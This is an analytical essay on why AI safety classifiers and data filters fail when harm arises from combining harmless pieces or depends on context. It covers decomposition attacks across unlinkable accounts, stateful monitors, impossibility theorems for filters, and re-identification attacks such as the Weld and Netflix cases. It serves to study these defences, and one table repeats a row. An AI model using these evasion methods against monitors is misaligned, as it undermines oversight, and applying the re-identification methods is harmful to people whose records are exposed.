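# Limits of classifier gates when harm depends on context and combination

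## What a classifier gate is, and how harmless items can combine into harm

A classifier gate is an automated filter that scores an item, such as an email, a question to a chatbot or the chatbot's answer, and then lets it pass, blocks it or sends it elsewhere. Spam filters are a familiar example. AI companies now put similar gates around their language models to keep the models from helping anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Employers use gates to keep confidential records, such as spreadsheets, from leaving the organization.

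Gates of this sort rest on the usually unstated assumption that each item is either harmful or harmless. This is mostly true for much of the traffic. An email selling fake watches, for example, is spam whoever opens it. The assumption fails when the harm comes from combining individually harmless items, or depends on who receives an item and what that person does with it. People who publish statistics and people who keep state secrets faced this problem long before language models existed, and much of the evidence on it comes from them.

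### From text to decision

Several gates screen requests to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, they check every request and cover everything the model reads: the latest message, files, web search results and stored memory. Text that the user never typed can therefore trigger a gate. If a user asks what a blood test result means, no gate should fire, and Opus 5.5 answers. If the user asks about a dual-use matter in virology (one with both legitimate and harmful uses), the system runs the request again on a fallback model, the less capable Opus 5, and shows the user a notice of the switch. If the user asks for a word-for-word copy of the model's internal reasoning, the system blocks the request without a fallback. The system can also stop an answer that is already under way.

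A classifier gate usually gives a text a numerical score, then uses that score to decide whether to block it. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page on machine learning, uses the example of a spam filter that gives each email a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that it is spam. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the filter treats every email that scores above it as spam. If s(x) is the score of item x and t is the threshold, the simplest gate blocks x when s(x) > t and otherwise lets it pass.

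Many gates are more elaborate. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a safety classifier that returns a verdict, the main category of harm, a confidence score for that category and any other categories that apply. An application can then automatically block a high-confidence request for help with a cyberattack, and send a doubtful request for, say, regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. The design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) has two thresholds. A classifier that needs little computing decides the cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and a language model that needs more computing decides those in between. Widening the gap between the thresholds therefore increases the computing required.

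A gate can be placed at several points. The earliest is before the model is trained. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, scored every document in a model's training data for dangerous material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a chosen threshold of 0.939. Once the model is in use, gates can check what users send in and what the model sends back. Data-loss prevention software is another kind of gate. It checks data leaving an organization, whether or not AI is involved, and blocks confidential material. It often works by matching patterns. In an example from Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, a nine-digit number counts as a US Social Security number only if an account number, a name or a date of birth appears within 250 characters of it.

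### Two errors and one threshold

A gate makes a false positive when it blocks a harmless item and a false negative when it lets a harmful one pass. In Google's example, a spam filter scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 stops both emails, while a threshold of 0.95 stops only the first. The higher threshold is an improvement only if the second email is legitimate, which its score does not establish.

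| Threshold | Action on the email scored 0.51 | If it is legitimate | If it is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Blocked | False positive | Correct |
| 0.95 | Passed | Correct | False negative |

A filter in use gives middling scores to thousands of emails, some legitimate and some not, so raising the threshold lets through more of both. Microsoft offers its customers this tradeoff as three settings. The low-confidence setting (65) misses the fewest harmful items and raises the most false alarms, the high-confidence setting (85) misses the most and raises the fewest, and the medium setting (75) falls between them. Reducing both errors at once requires a classifier whose scores better separate harmful items from harmless ones.

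Choosing the threshold means judging how much harm each kind of error would do. Anthropic launched another of its models, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing, but Anthropic still keeps what it calls a safety margin, a band of requests that the gate stops even though they are very likely benign. False positives can also harm security. Microsoft warns that they overwhelm the staff who have to check them, which makes a real threat more likely to slip through. When the base rate, the share of all items that are harmful, is tiny, even an accurate gate can stop more harmless items than harmful ones.

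A gate's error rate depends on the inputs it receives. The classifiers tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26.05% of those in a harder set. Larger classifiers generally did better on such questions at the same level of robustness, and the researchers concluded that the errors came mainly from the classifier's limited grasp of chemistry. That seems right for exam questions, because they have a correct label and a more knowledgeable classifier is more likely to find it.

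### Combination and context

Some items have no correct label on their own, sometimes because they are harmful only in combination. In New Zealand Police's *Northland Police remind holiday-goers to look after their property* (2016), officers warned that people who share their holiday plans on social media often make it clear that their home will be vacant, and often include information that could identify the address. The address alone is no secret, since it is printed on every parcel the household receives, and a burglar who knew only the holiday dates would not know which house to target. A filter that examined the dates and the address separately would have no good reason to stop either.

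A harmful combination is a set of items that together enable harm, although no item does so alone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), a study of how to test systems that watch AI conversations for misuse, separates direct harm, where a single message realises a harmful intent, from cases where only several messages together do. It also treats the set of harmful intents as unknowable in advance, so nobody can give the monitor a complete list of what to look for.

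Whether a gate can detect a combination depends partly on its memory. A stateless gate classifies each item alone, while a stateful gate also uses earlier items from the same or related sources. How much a stateless gate misses depends on what counts as one item. If each item is a whole conversation, the gate can in principle detect a combination when both halves are in that conversation, but not when one half arrived the day before in another conversation.

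*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) compared the two approaches on cyberattacks spread over many conversations, with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. To catch 85% of the attack campaigns, the standard monitor had to refuse something in 9.01% of the harmless conversations, compared with 4.30% for the stateful monitor. The researchers say this helps with distributed attacks but does not solve them, and refusing something in about one in 23 harmless conversations still causes considerable friction.

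Reviewing items together can also correct false positives. Anthropic's classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons produced no false positives on several hundred synthetic test prompts, but on real traffic it flagged some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of the news.

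An item may also lack a fixed label because of context, since the same item can be harmless for one recipient and harmful for another. A doctor can use a patient's diagnosis to treat the illness, while an employer can use it to pass the patient over for promotion. American law treats the two recipients differently through the HIPAA Privacy Rule, which governs how health-care providers and insurers handle patient records. If an employer asks a provider directly for information about a patient, the rule bars the provider from sharing it without the patient's authorization, unless other laws require it, according to *Employers and Health Information in the Workplace*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services. But the employer may ask the patient for a doctor's note to support a claim for sick leave. The label therefore depends on who passes the information on and for what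 purpose, as well as on who receives it.

The same is true of scientific knowledge. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask about those components in exactly the same words.

Combination and context call for different remedies. A longer memory may help a gate connect an address with a holiday date. It doesn't help with the diagnosis, because the employer hasn't combined it with anything and knows exactly what the doctor knows. The gate lacks information about who is receiving the diagnosis. Providers try to supply that kind of information through trusted access, which means looser filtering for users whose identity and purpose they have checked.

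Data-loss prevention takes a little account of both context and combination. Microsoft's *What the DLP policy templates include* describes a template for Australian financial data that applies only when someone shares the data with people outside the organization. The template has one rule for one to nine matches of a given type, such as tax file numbers, and another for ten or more. The recipient and the number of matches are crude proxies for context and accumulation, but they give the gate information that the text of a single tax number could not.

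### What the recipient already knows

In practice the two problems often occur together, because the recipient may already have the rest of a harmful combination. Information that the recipient already knows or can find elsewhere, but that is not available to the gate, is usually called auxiliary information. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) show its effect with an invented case in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*.

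Two hospitals in the same city each publish a table of discharged patients without names. Each has also blurred the quasi-identifiers, ordinary attributes such as age and postal code that help single a person out when joined with other data. In the first table every patient shares these blurred attributes with at least three others, and in the second with at least five. (Computer scientists call this property k-anonymity, here with k = 4 and k = 6.) Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in zip code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. In the first table she could be any of four patients, whose conditions are AIDS, heart disease and viral infection. In the second she could be any of six, with AIDS, tuberculosis, flu and cancer among them. The employer has only to intersect the two lists:

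{AIDS, heart disease, viral infection} ∩ {AIDS, tuberculosis, flu, cancer} = {AIDS}

The first table left three possible diagnoses and the second left four, but together they leave only one. Both hospitals met their own standard, and neither could have found the problem by inspecting its own table more carefully. Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in the anonymization schemes, since nobody designed them for independent releases. Other methods, such as differential privacy, do withstand combined releases. Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the published results, which provably protects people whatever the recipient knows.

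The recipient matters in EU law too, where the same file can be personal data for the sender but not for the recipient. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, sent the consulting firm Deloitte comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, with the commenters' identities disguised. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that such data are not personal data in all cases and for every person, because the disguise may effectively prevent anyone but the original holder from identifying the commenters. However, the court assessed the Board's own duty to inform people from the Board's position when it collected the comments.

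### Anonymization as a test case

Anonymization is a good test of gates in general because it, too, has largely worked by labelling items one at a time. Under the HIPAA rule's "safe harbor" method, a hospital must remove 18 types of identifier listed by HHS, including names, telephone numbers and full-face photographs, before it may treat a record as anonymous. It must remove the birth date but may keep the year for most patients. It may also keep the first three digits of a zip code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. The method uses a checklist rather than a trained classifier, but it works like a stateless gate because it marks each field as identifying or safe and releases the safe ones.

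The rule's drafters evidently saw this weakness, because they also required that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone "alone or in combination with other information". HHS acknowledges that a very small risk remains even when a hospital applies the method properly. The added requirement covers only what the hospital knows, however, and Alice's employer could identify her without the hospital knowing that this was possible.

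The field is useful as evidence because its failures can be counted. Re-identification means attaching a name to a record that had its names removed. Where the true identities are on file, researchers can check whether each guess is right, and they have done so for decades. Gates on dangerous knowledge have no such measure, because how much an answer helped someone towards a weapon is a matter of degree and seldom comes to light. The comparison is also a little unfair to AI gates, because a hospital cannot call back a table it has published, whereas a company that runs a language model can still refuse the next request.

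## What judging one item at a time can and cannot detect

Some of a stateless gate's errors come from misjudging the text, and a better classifier would remove them. Others would remain even if the classifier interpreted the text perfectly, because harmful and innocent people send the same items. Basic probability theory separates these two kinds of error and shows how many innocent requests a gate must refuse to stop a harmful combination piece by piece.

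### The likelihood ratio

Suppose a gate receives an item x, and call its sender harmful or innocent according to what the sender means to do with the answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds that the sender is harmful:

P(harmful | x) / P(innocent | x) = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | innocent)] × [P(harmful) / P(innocent)]

The last factor is the base rate written as odds, which is the same for every item. Only the factor before it, the likelihood ratio, depends on x. It is how often harmful senders send x divided by how often innocent senders do. A gate that receives only x has no other basis for telling the two kinds of sender apart. The statistics course notes *Lecture 3* prove the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that among all gates with a given false-positive rate, the one that catches the largest share of harmful items blocks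 x whenever the likelihood ratio of x exceeds some cutoff.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that burglars ask how a pin-tumbler lock works in 3 of every 1,000 messages, and everyone else, including hobbyists, students and people who are locked out, asks in 1 of every 1,000. The question is then three times as common among burglars. If one sender in 100,000 is a burglar, seeing the question raises the probability that its sender is a burglar to about 3 in 100,000. A better classifier may recognise the question in more wordings, but it cannot raise the ratio, which depends on who asks about locks. A better classifier could have avoided the false positives on chemistry exam questions, because the text of those questions was enough to determine the correct label.

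The ratio also caps what a gate can achieve overall. If no item has a ratio above K, then whichever items the gate blocks,

share of harmful items blocked ≤ K × share of innocent items blocked

because the inequality holds for each blocked item and therefore for their sum. With K = 3, catching 90% of the burglars' questions means refusing at least 30% of everybody else's. Differential privacy imposes a cap of this kind on purpose, and *Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) gives the same inequality for it.

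If every item that innocent people send might also come from a harmful sender, a gate that must never let a harmful item pass has to block everything. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves a graded version of this limit for gates that decide which changes an AI system may make to its own parameters. If the gate accepts a share δ of unsafe changes, the share of safe changes it accepts is at most C × δ^β, where C and β depend on how much safe and unsafe changes overlap and β lies between 0 and 1. In one worked case, with a million proposed changes and a total risk budget of one unsafe acceptance, a classifier accepts at most about 87 safe changes, while a gate that requires a mathematical proof of safety accepts about 500,000. Requiring a proof works there because the safety of a parameter change is a property of the change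 itself. It does not work when the harm depends on what a person will do with the answer to a question, because that can't be proved from the question's text.

Having more items from the same sender makes detection easier. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows this for the related problem of telling machine-written text from human text. Detection depends on the total variation distance δ between the two sources, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. With δ = 0.1 and a single sample, even the best detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one at most 59.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With n independent samples, both error rates fall to e^(−nδ²/2) or less, so a thousand samples bring them below 1%.

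But someone who needs four pieces of information does not send a thousand requests. Four independent samples give a distance of at most 0.4, so the share of harmful senders caught can exceed the share of innocent senders wrongly flagged by at most 40 percentage points. The gate must also recognize that the four samples came from one sender, which is difficult in itself. The 0.4 limit treats the samples as separate clues, each slightly informative. The parts of a harmful combination can be much less informative than that individually and much more informative together.

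### Pieces that carry no information alone

The extreme case needs only one secret bit, s, which is 1 if a merger is going ahead and 0 if it is not. A coin toss determines a second bit, a, and a third bit, b, equals a XOR s. The XOR of two bits is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, so a XOR b gives back s.

| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin gives a = 0 | b = 0 | b = 1 |
| Coin gives a = 1 | b = 1 | b = 0 |

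Whatever the secret is, a and b are each 0 half the time. The likelihood ratio between the two possible secrets is exactly 1 for either piece, so no classifier, however capable, can learn anything about the merger without seeing both pieces, which together determine the secret.

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, extended the idea to n pieces, or shares, of which any k are enough. One of the paper's examples is a company that wants three executives to approve every cheque. Each executive carries a share of the secret signing key, and a dishonest one needs at least two accomplices. To split a secret number D, the company picks a prime p larger than both D and n, and a random polynomial whose constant term is D:

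q(x) = D + a₁x + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

The shares are q(1), …, q(n). Any k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1, so k shares give D = q(0). With k − 1 shares, every candidate value of D fits exactly one polynomial, and these polynomials are all equally likely.

For example, suppose k = 2, p = 11, D = 7 and the random coefficient is 3, so that q(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11). The first three shares are 10, 2 and 5. The first share alone is consistent with all eleven possible values of D, since D = 0 fits with coefficient 10, D = 1 with coefficient 9, and so on. Adding the second share leaves only D = 7. In a scheme with k = 100, the first 99 shares together reveal nothing about the secret, and adding the hundredth reveals all of it.

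This example differs from ordinary traffic in two ways. First, a share reveals nothing about the secret, but it may still be recognizable as a share, and a company could decide to block every unexplained string of random digits. Second, practical knowledge can rarely be split into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. A person who asks for one part of a dangerous procedure is probably somewhat more likely than average to want the rest, so the ratio for a real piece is usually above 1. How far above has to be measured.

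*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives the smallest formal case of harm from combination. Two AI agents have one capability each, and neither can reach a forbidden goal alone, but a single rule lets the two capabilities together produce it. Checking each agent separately finds both safe. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old, and the paper's data on recorded tasks are more useful. Of 900 tasks in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6% had at least one step that required two or more earlier results at once. Those tasks were harmless, so the figure shows that such dependencies are common but doesn't estimate how often they cause harm.

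*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a more realistic example of a leak, involving a scheduling assistant. A user lets the assistant share which calendar slots are free, but not why the others are busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when the same slot is a confidential job interview, although both days are free in either case. Each offer is permissible, but the choice of day depends on the reason the assistant may not share.

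Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind. Each run taken alone complies with the policy, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm. The researchers also had nine language models judge an example. The models approved almost all the individual actions but flagged the problem when they saw both runs side by side. The theorem's weak point is that it assumes no false alarms at all. A stricter monitor could block every offer the assistant makes after reading private entries, which would stop the leak but also prevent most of the scheduling.

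### Rare harm among millions of requests

When harm is very rare, most of the requests a gate flags can be harmless even if its likelihood ratio is high. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its gate catches 95% of the harmful requests and has a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Requests per day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Innocent | 9,999,900 | about 99,999 |

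That makes 95 true flags among about 100,000, or roughly one in 1,050. A flag is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of harm by 95, but the odds started at one to 99,999. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five true flags. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is also what limits the performance of software that watches computer systems for break-ins.

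Whether such a gate is worth having depends on what happens after a flag. If people spend two minutes reviewing each flag, the service needs more than 400 reviewers working eight-hour days. If a flag only sends the request to a fallback model, one innocent request in a hundred gets a somewhat worse answer, which may be worthwhile to stop 95 attempts at something catastrophic. A second classifier with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged requests, would leave about 90 true flags among 1,090. But this holds only if the two classifiers make independent errors, which is least likely when innocent and harmful people write the same thing.

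### The price of blocking pieces at random

The gate in that example could rely on harmful requests looking different from innocent ones. Now suppose that a harmful result takes four pieces of information, and that innocent users ask for each of them in the same words. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the gate can do no better than block some share b of the requests for those pieces. If it blocks each request independently, someone who asks for all four gets them with probability (1 − b)⁴. To hold that to 10%, the gate needs

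(1 − b)⁴ = 0.10, which gives b ≈ 0.44

It therefore refuses 44% of innocent requests for those pieces as well. If the attacker can try three times for each piece, the gate keeps a piece back only by blocking all three attempts, which has probability b³. The condition becomes

(1 − b³)⁴ = 0.10, which gives b ≈ 0.76

A gate that kept b at 0.44 would let the attacker succeed about 70% of the time.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, give the general form of this expression and prove that success becomes practically certain as the number of independent tries grows, unless the gate always blocks at least one necessary piece. They also point out that classifying individual requests more accurately cannot resolve the ambiguity.

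An innocent user who also tries three times has a b³ chance of never getting an answer, which is again 44%. The share of innocent users who never get the piece is therefore the same as before, and the extra refusals are mostly an annoyance. Sun and colleagues also find that the tradeoff between security and usefulness in their model does not depend on the number of tries when they count only the users who never get an answer.

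### When blocking one piece is enough

The attacker needs all four pieces, so spreading refusals over them is wasteful. Suppose innocent users request the pieces 40,000, 25,000, 5,000 and 50 times a day.

| Policy | Chance that the attacker gets all four | Innocent first requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|
| Block each piece 44% of the time; attacker has one try | 10% | about 30,700 |
| Block each piece 76% of the time; attacker has three tries | 10% | about 53,200 |
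| Always block the rarest piece | 0% | 50 |

A stateless gate works well when at least one necessary piece is rare among innocent users and blocking that piece is enough to prevent the harm. The gate then needs no memory and doesn't need to see the other three requests. Retrying won't get past the gate if it recognises the piece every time, and a better classifier does help with that.

Sun and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest policy under their assumptions, which include a single attempt per piece and no way to tell the attacker's request from an innocent one for the same piece. For one harmful task, let D be the number of innocent requests for the least-requested necessary piece, and B the expected number of them that the gate blocks. The lowest achievable success rate for the attacker is then

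1 − B/D

down to zero when B = D. Halving the attacker's chances costs half of the innocent requests for that piece, and the popularity of the other pieces does not matter.

If a gate blocks the rarest piece of a task, the number of innocent requests it refuses depends on how rare that piece is. For 91 programming tasks that language models refuse, Sun and colleagues assembled 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. Blocking the least-requested piece of every task would refuse 1,998 of them, or 17.5%. But the researchers generated the innocent requests themselves, so the counts don't measure how often people would request each piece on a real service, where one piece might be far rarer than the others or every piece might be routine.

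The condition can also fail when two different pieces would work equally well at the same step. Blocking only one of them doesn't stop the attacker, so the gate has to block at least one piece from every complete combination. The condition also fails when the attacker already has the rare piece or can look it up, because blocking it then keeps it from innocent users without stopping the attacker.

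When every piece of a harmful combination is in common use, a gate has to base its decision on something other than the single request. It can allow a request from a recognisable group of innocent users and block the same request from an unfamiliar group, but attackers can use accounts that the service cannot link. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes a limit on the total information a user can expect to gain about a forbidden conclusion from all the answers together, and proves that such a limit also restricts what innocent users can learn.

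### Theorems on the limits of filtering

Likelihood ratios limit what a gate can detect, even with unlimited computing power. Other theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 covers what a gate can compute, including cases where the text contains the evidence.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove a limit on prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts for it that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent source. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computation to solve and that extra processors do not speed up. The filter may query the model during its own training, but it has no access to the model's internal workings.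 Other theorems cover filters that rewrite prompts, filters that check answers and, when the model cooperates with the attacker, filters with more computing power. The theorem about answers holds even for filters that run longer than the model, but its proof constructs the standard of harm as well as the model.

The assumption about speed is realistic, since a company wants its gate to use much less compute than the model behind it. The weak point is the model that Ball and colleagues construct, which they concede may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for example, a flaw that had seemed theoretical let thieves steal more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts. That is a fair warning against promising too much, but their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe goes further than the theorem.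 The theorem rules out a filtering method that works for every possible model, but not one that works well for a particular model. A company that owns its model can also give the gate access to the model's internals, as Google did with its probes for Gemini.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns defences that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. If similar prompts always get similar rewrites and safe prompts pass through unchanged, some prompt must still lead to an unsafe output. The theorem does not cover a gate that only blocks or passes prompts, because such a gate can block one prompt and pass a very similar one.

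Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, show that if a model can produce every finite string of text, an error-free gate exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers whether an output breaks the rule. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, because an algorithm that decided it could also decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do. For an undecidable policy, every gate misjudges infinitely many outputs, and a gate that blocks all the forbidden ones also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

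A gate can make infinitely many errors and still rarely err in practice, because all of the errors could fall on strings that no one will ever see. Amer and colleagues state that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate, and they do not analyze combinations of permitted outputs. If outputs have a maximum length, an error-free gate exists in principle, though it may be impractical to build or run. A monitor that watches a running program and can stop each action before it happens can also enforce a policy without error, provided that the policy names the forbidden actions. For rules about what a text means or what effect it has, Amer and colleagues recommend that policymakers specify a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and adversary for which it should hold.

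## Identifying people from ordinary attributes

A hospital that shares patient records for research usually begins by deleting the names. The remaining table still contains quasi-identifiers, such as birth dates and postal codes, each of which fits thousands of people. Whether the table identifies anyone depends on how rare the combinations of these attributes are and what other lists the recipient can get.

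### Joining two lists

An attacker can re-identify a record by finding a second list that includes names and looking for entries that match the record on every attribute the two lists share. If only one named person matches, the attacker can attach that name to everything else in the record.

In the 1990s, Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, by joining two lists. The state's Group Insurance Commission had released the first, a claims database on 135,000 patients, according to *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). It had no names, but it did have birth dates, sexes and five-digit ZIP codes. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes how she bought the second, the voter list for the city of Cambridge, for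 $20. It covered 54,805 voters.

| | Hospital data | Voter list |
|---|---|---|
| Name and address | Removed | Present |
| Birth date | July 31, 1945 | July 31, 1945 |
| Sex | Male | Male |
| ZIP code | 02138 | 02138 |
| Diagnoses and treatment | Present | Absent |

Weld confirmed that the records were his, as Hayes (2014) reports in *Uniquely Me!*, an article on the mathematics of identification.

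Checking each column separately would not have revealed the problem. In Sweeney's made-up table of 12 patients, six are Black and six are white, and seven are men and five are women. No race or sex is rare, but only one patient is a white woman. Rarity also depends on place. In most American towns, "Black" and "female" would together describe a large group, but the 1990 census counted only two Black women in Hampshire, Illinois.

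### How many people are unique

The arithmetic behind Sweeney's match is simple. Take a ZIP code with 10,000 residents and assume that people live to 80. There are then 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If residents are spread evenly at random over these combinations, the chance that none of the other 9,999 shares a given person's combination is

(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84

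so about 8,400 of the 10,000 residents are unique. With 25,000 residents the share falls to about 65%.

Because real populations are uneven, Sweeney used 1990 census data and concluded that 87% of Americans, or 216 million people, had a combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date that likely made them unique. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the analysis and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap between the two 1990 estimates, but suspected that it came partly from how the 1990 census reported data by ZIP code.

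A likelier explanation is that the two papers count differently. Sweeney divided each ZIP code into age bands and compared the number of people in a band with the number of possible combinations. For ages 19 to 24 there are 365 × 2 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. If the band had 4,380 residents or fewer, Sweeney counted all of them as likely unique, and if it had more, none of them. But 4,380 people falling at random on 4,380 combinations do not get one each. Some combinations get two or three people and others get nobody, which leaves only about 37% of the people alone. Golle estimated the number who are alone directly. Among n people of the same sex and birth year in one area, it is

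n × (364/365)^(n−1)

on the assumption that births are spread evenly over the year.

In one of Sweeney's own examples, ZIP code 10475 in New York, every age band was below its limit, so Sweeney's rule counts all 37,077 residents as unique. If birth dates were spread evenly within each band, only about half would be. The rule can also undercount. In the ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, 4,666 people were aged 19 to 24, just over the limit, so the rule counts none of them as unique, although roughly a third would be if their birth dates were evenly spread. Over the whole country, the rule evidently overcounts more than it undercounts, and Golle's figure is the better estimate of how many people are unique.

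Hayes also gets 87%, by assuming that every ZIP code has 10,000 people and that birth dates span a hundred years. Many Americans live in ZIP codes with far more than 10,000 people, so the match with Sweeney's number is a coincidence and doesn't independently support it.

Golle's results for 2000 also show how much depends on the exact birth date:

| Known besides sex | Unique within ZIP code | Unique within county |
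|---|---|---|
| Full birth date | 63.3% | 14.8% |
| Birth month and year | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Full birth date | 63.3% | 14.8% |

People who are not unique may still be easy to identify. 43.6% of Americans share their county, sex and full birth date with at most four others. The risk rises quickly after age 50 because fewer people remain in each birth year, so older patients, who appear most often in medical data, are also the easiest to single out.

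### From a unique record to a name

A person whose attributes are unique in the population may still be missing from every list the attacker has. A record may also match only one name on a list but belong to someone who is not on it. Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University raised this second problem as an objection to the Massachusetts case. As Hayes recounts it, nobody can prove a combination of attributes unique without a register of the whole population, and voter lists are far from complete. Another man born on July 31, 1945 could have lived in Weld's ZIP code without registering to vote.

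Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, put a number on that possibility. From a 5% sample of census records they estimated how common each attribute is and how strongly each pair of attributes goes together, and used this to predict how many people share a full combination. They put the chance that Weld was unique at 58%. The chance that the match was correct is higher, because a match can be right even when someone else fits. If T other people share the combination, a random pick among them is right with probability 1/(1 + T). Averaging over the possible values of T gives approximately

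chance of a correct match ≈ (1 − u) / (−ln u)

where u is the chance of being unique. For u = 0.58 this is 0.42/0.545, or 77%. If the records had also included the number of children (Weld had five), the chance would have been 99.8%.

So Barth-Jones was right that three attributes did not prove the match. But the match was correct, and a match can cause harm without being proven. If an employer rejects applicants based on matches that are each 77% likely to be correct, about 77% of them will be rejected because of their own medical records, and the other 23% because of a stranger's illness.

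Critics of re-identification research have used the same uncertainty to defend incomplete releases. If an insurer publishes records of only 1% of its customers, they argue, an attacker who finds one match cannot know whether the other 99% include a better one. Rocher and colleagues tested this by fitting their model to 1% samples of populations for which they had all the records. Among the American records that the model rated more than 95% likely to be unique, 5.26% were not. An attacker can therefore often tell which matches to trust, and publishing a sample protects mainly the people whose attributes are common.

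A better test of how often uniqueness leads to a name came from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers post their genetic data publicly. Sweeney and colleagues reviewed 1,130 profiles, of which 579 gave a birth date, sex and ZIP code. According to Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, they named 241 of those 579 people, or 42%, using voter lists and other public records. The project confirmed 97% of the names, allowing for nicknames. According to Hayes, voter lists alone supplied 130 of the names, and the project confirmed at least 121 of those. If Golle's 63% applied to these volunteers, about 365 would have been unique, nearly three times as many as the voter lists could name. Much of the protection came from gaps in the lists, which the hospital or project publishing the data cannot control.

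### Films, phone locations and card payments

A voter list shares only a few attributes with a medical record, but records of behaviour contain hundreds of entries per person, and almost any of them can be a quasi-identifier to someone who knows it.

In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told the public that it had removed all identifying information, so that "all that remains are ratings and dates". Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested how much an attacker would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their algorithm scores every record by how closely it fits the ratings and dates the attacker knows. It gives more weight to rarely rated films, so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one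 with 100,000. The algorithm declares a match only if the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores.

The algorithm could single out 99% of the records from eight ratings and their dates, even if two ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. Netflix had released fewer than one in eight of its subscribers' records, so a target might not be in the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov therefore also deleted the target's record and ran the search again. The algorithm usually returned no match, which answers much of the worry about false matches.

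In these experiments the "known" ratings came from the Netflix records themselves, with errors added. To test the method with outside information, Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the public ratings of a few dozen IMDb users with the Netflix records and found two apparent matches. These scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next candidate. From one user's full Netflix history they could infer political and religious views that the public ratings did not reveal. Nobody confirmed either identity, and a few dozen users are too few to estimate a success rate. The researchers had firmer evidence from two acquaintances who supplied their own rating histories. Both were in the release, with 1 of 306 ratings altered for one and 5 of 229 for the other. Netflix had suggested that even subscribers who knew all their own ratings probably could not find themselves in the data.

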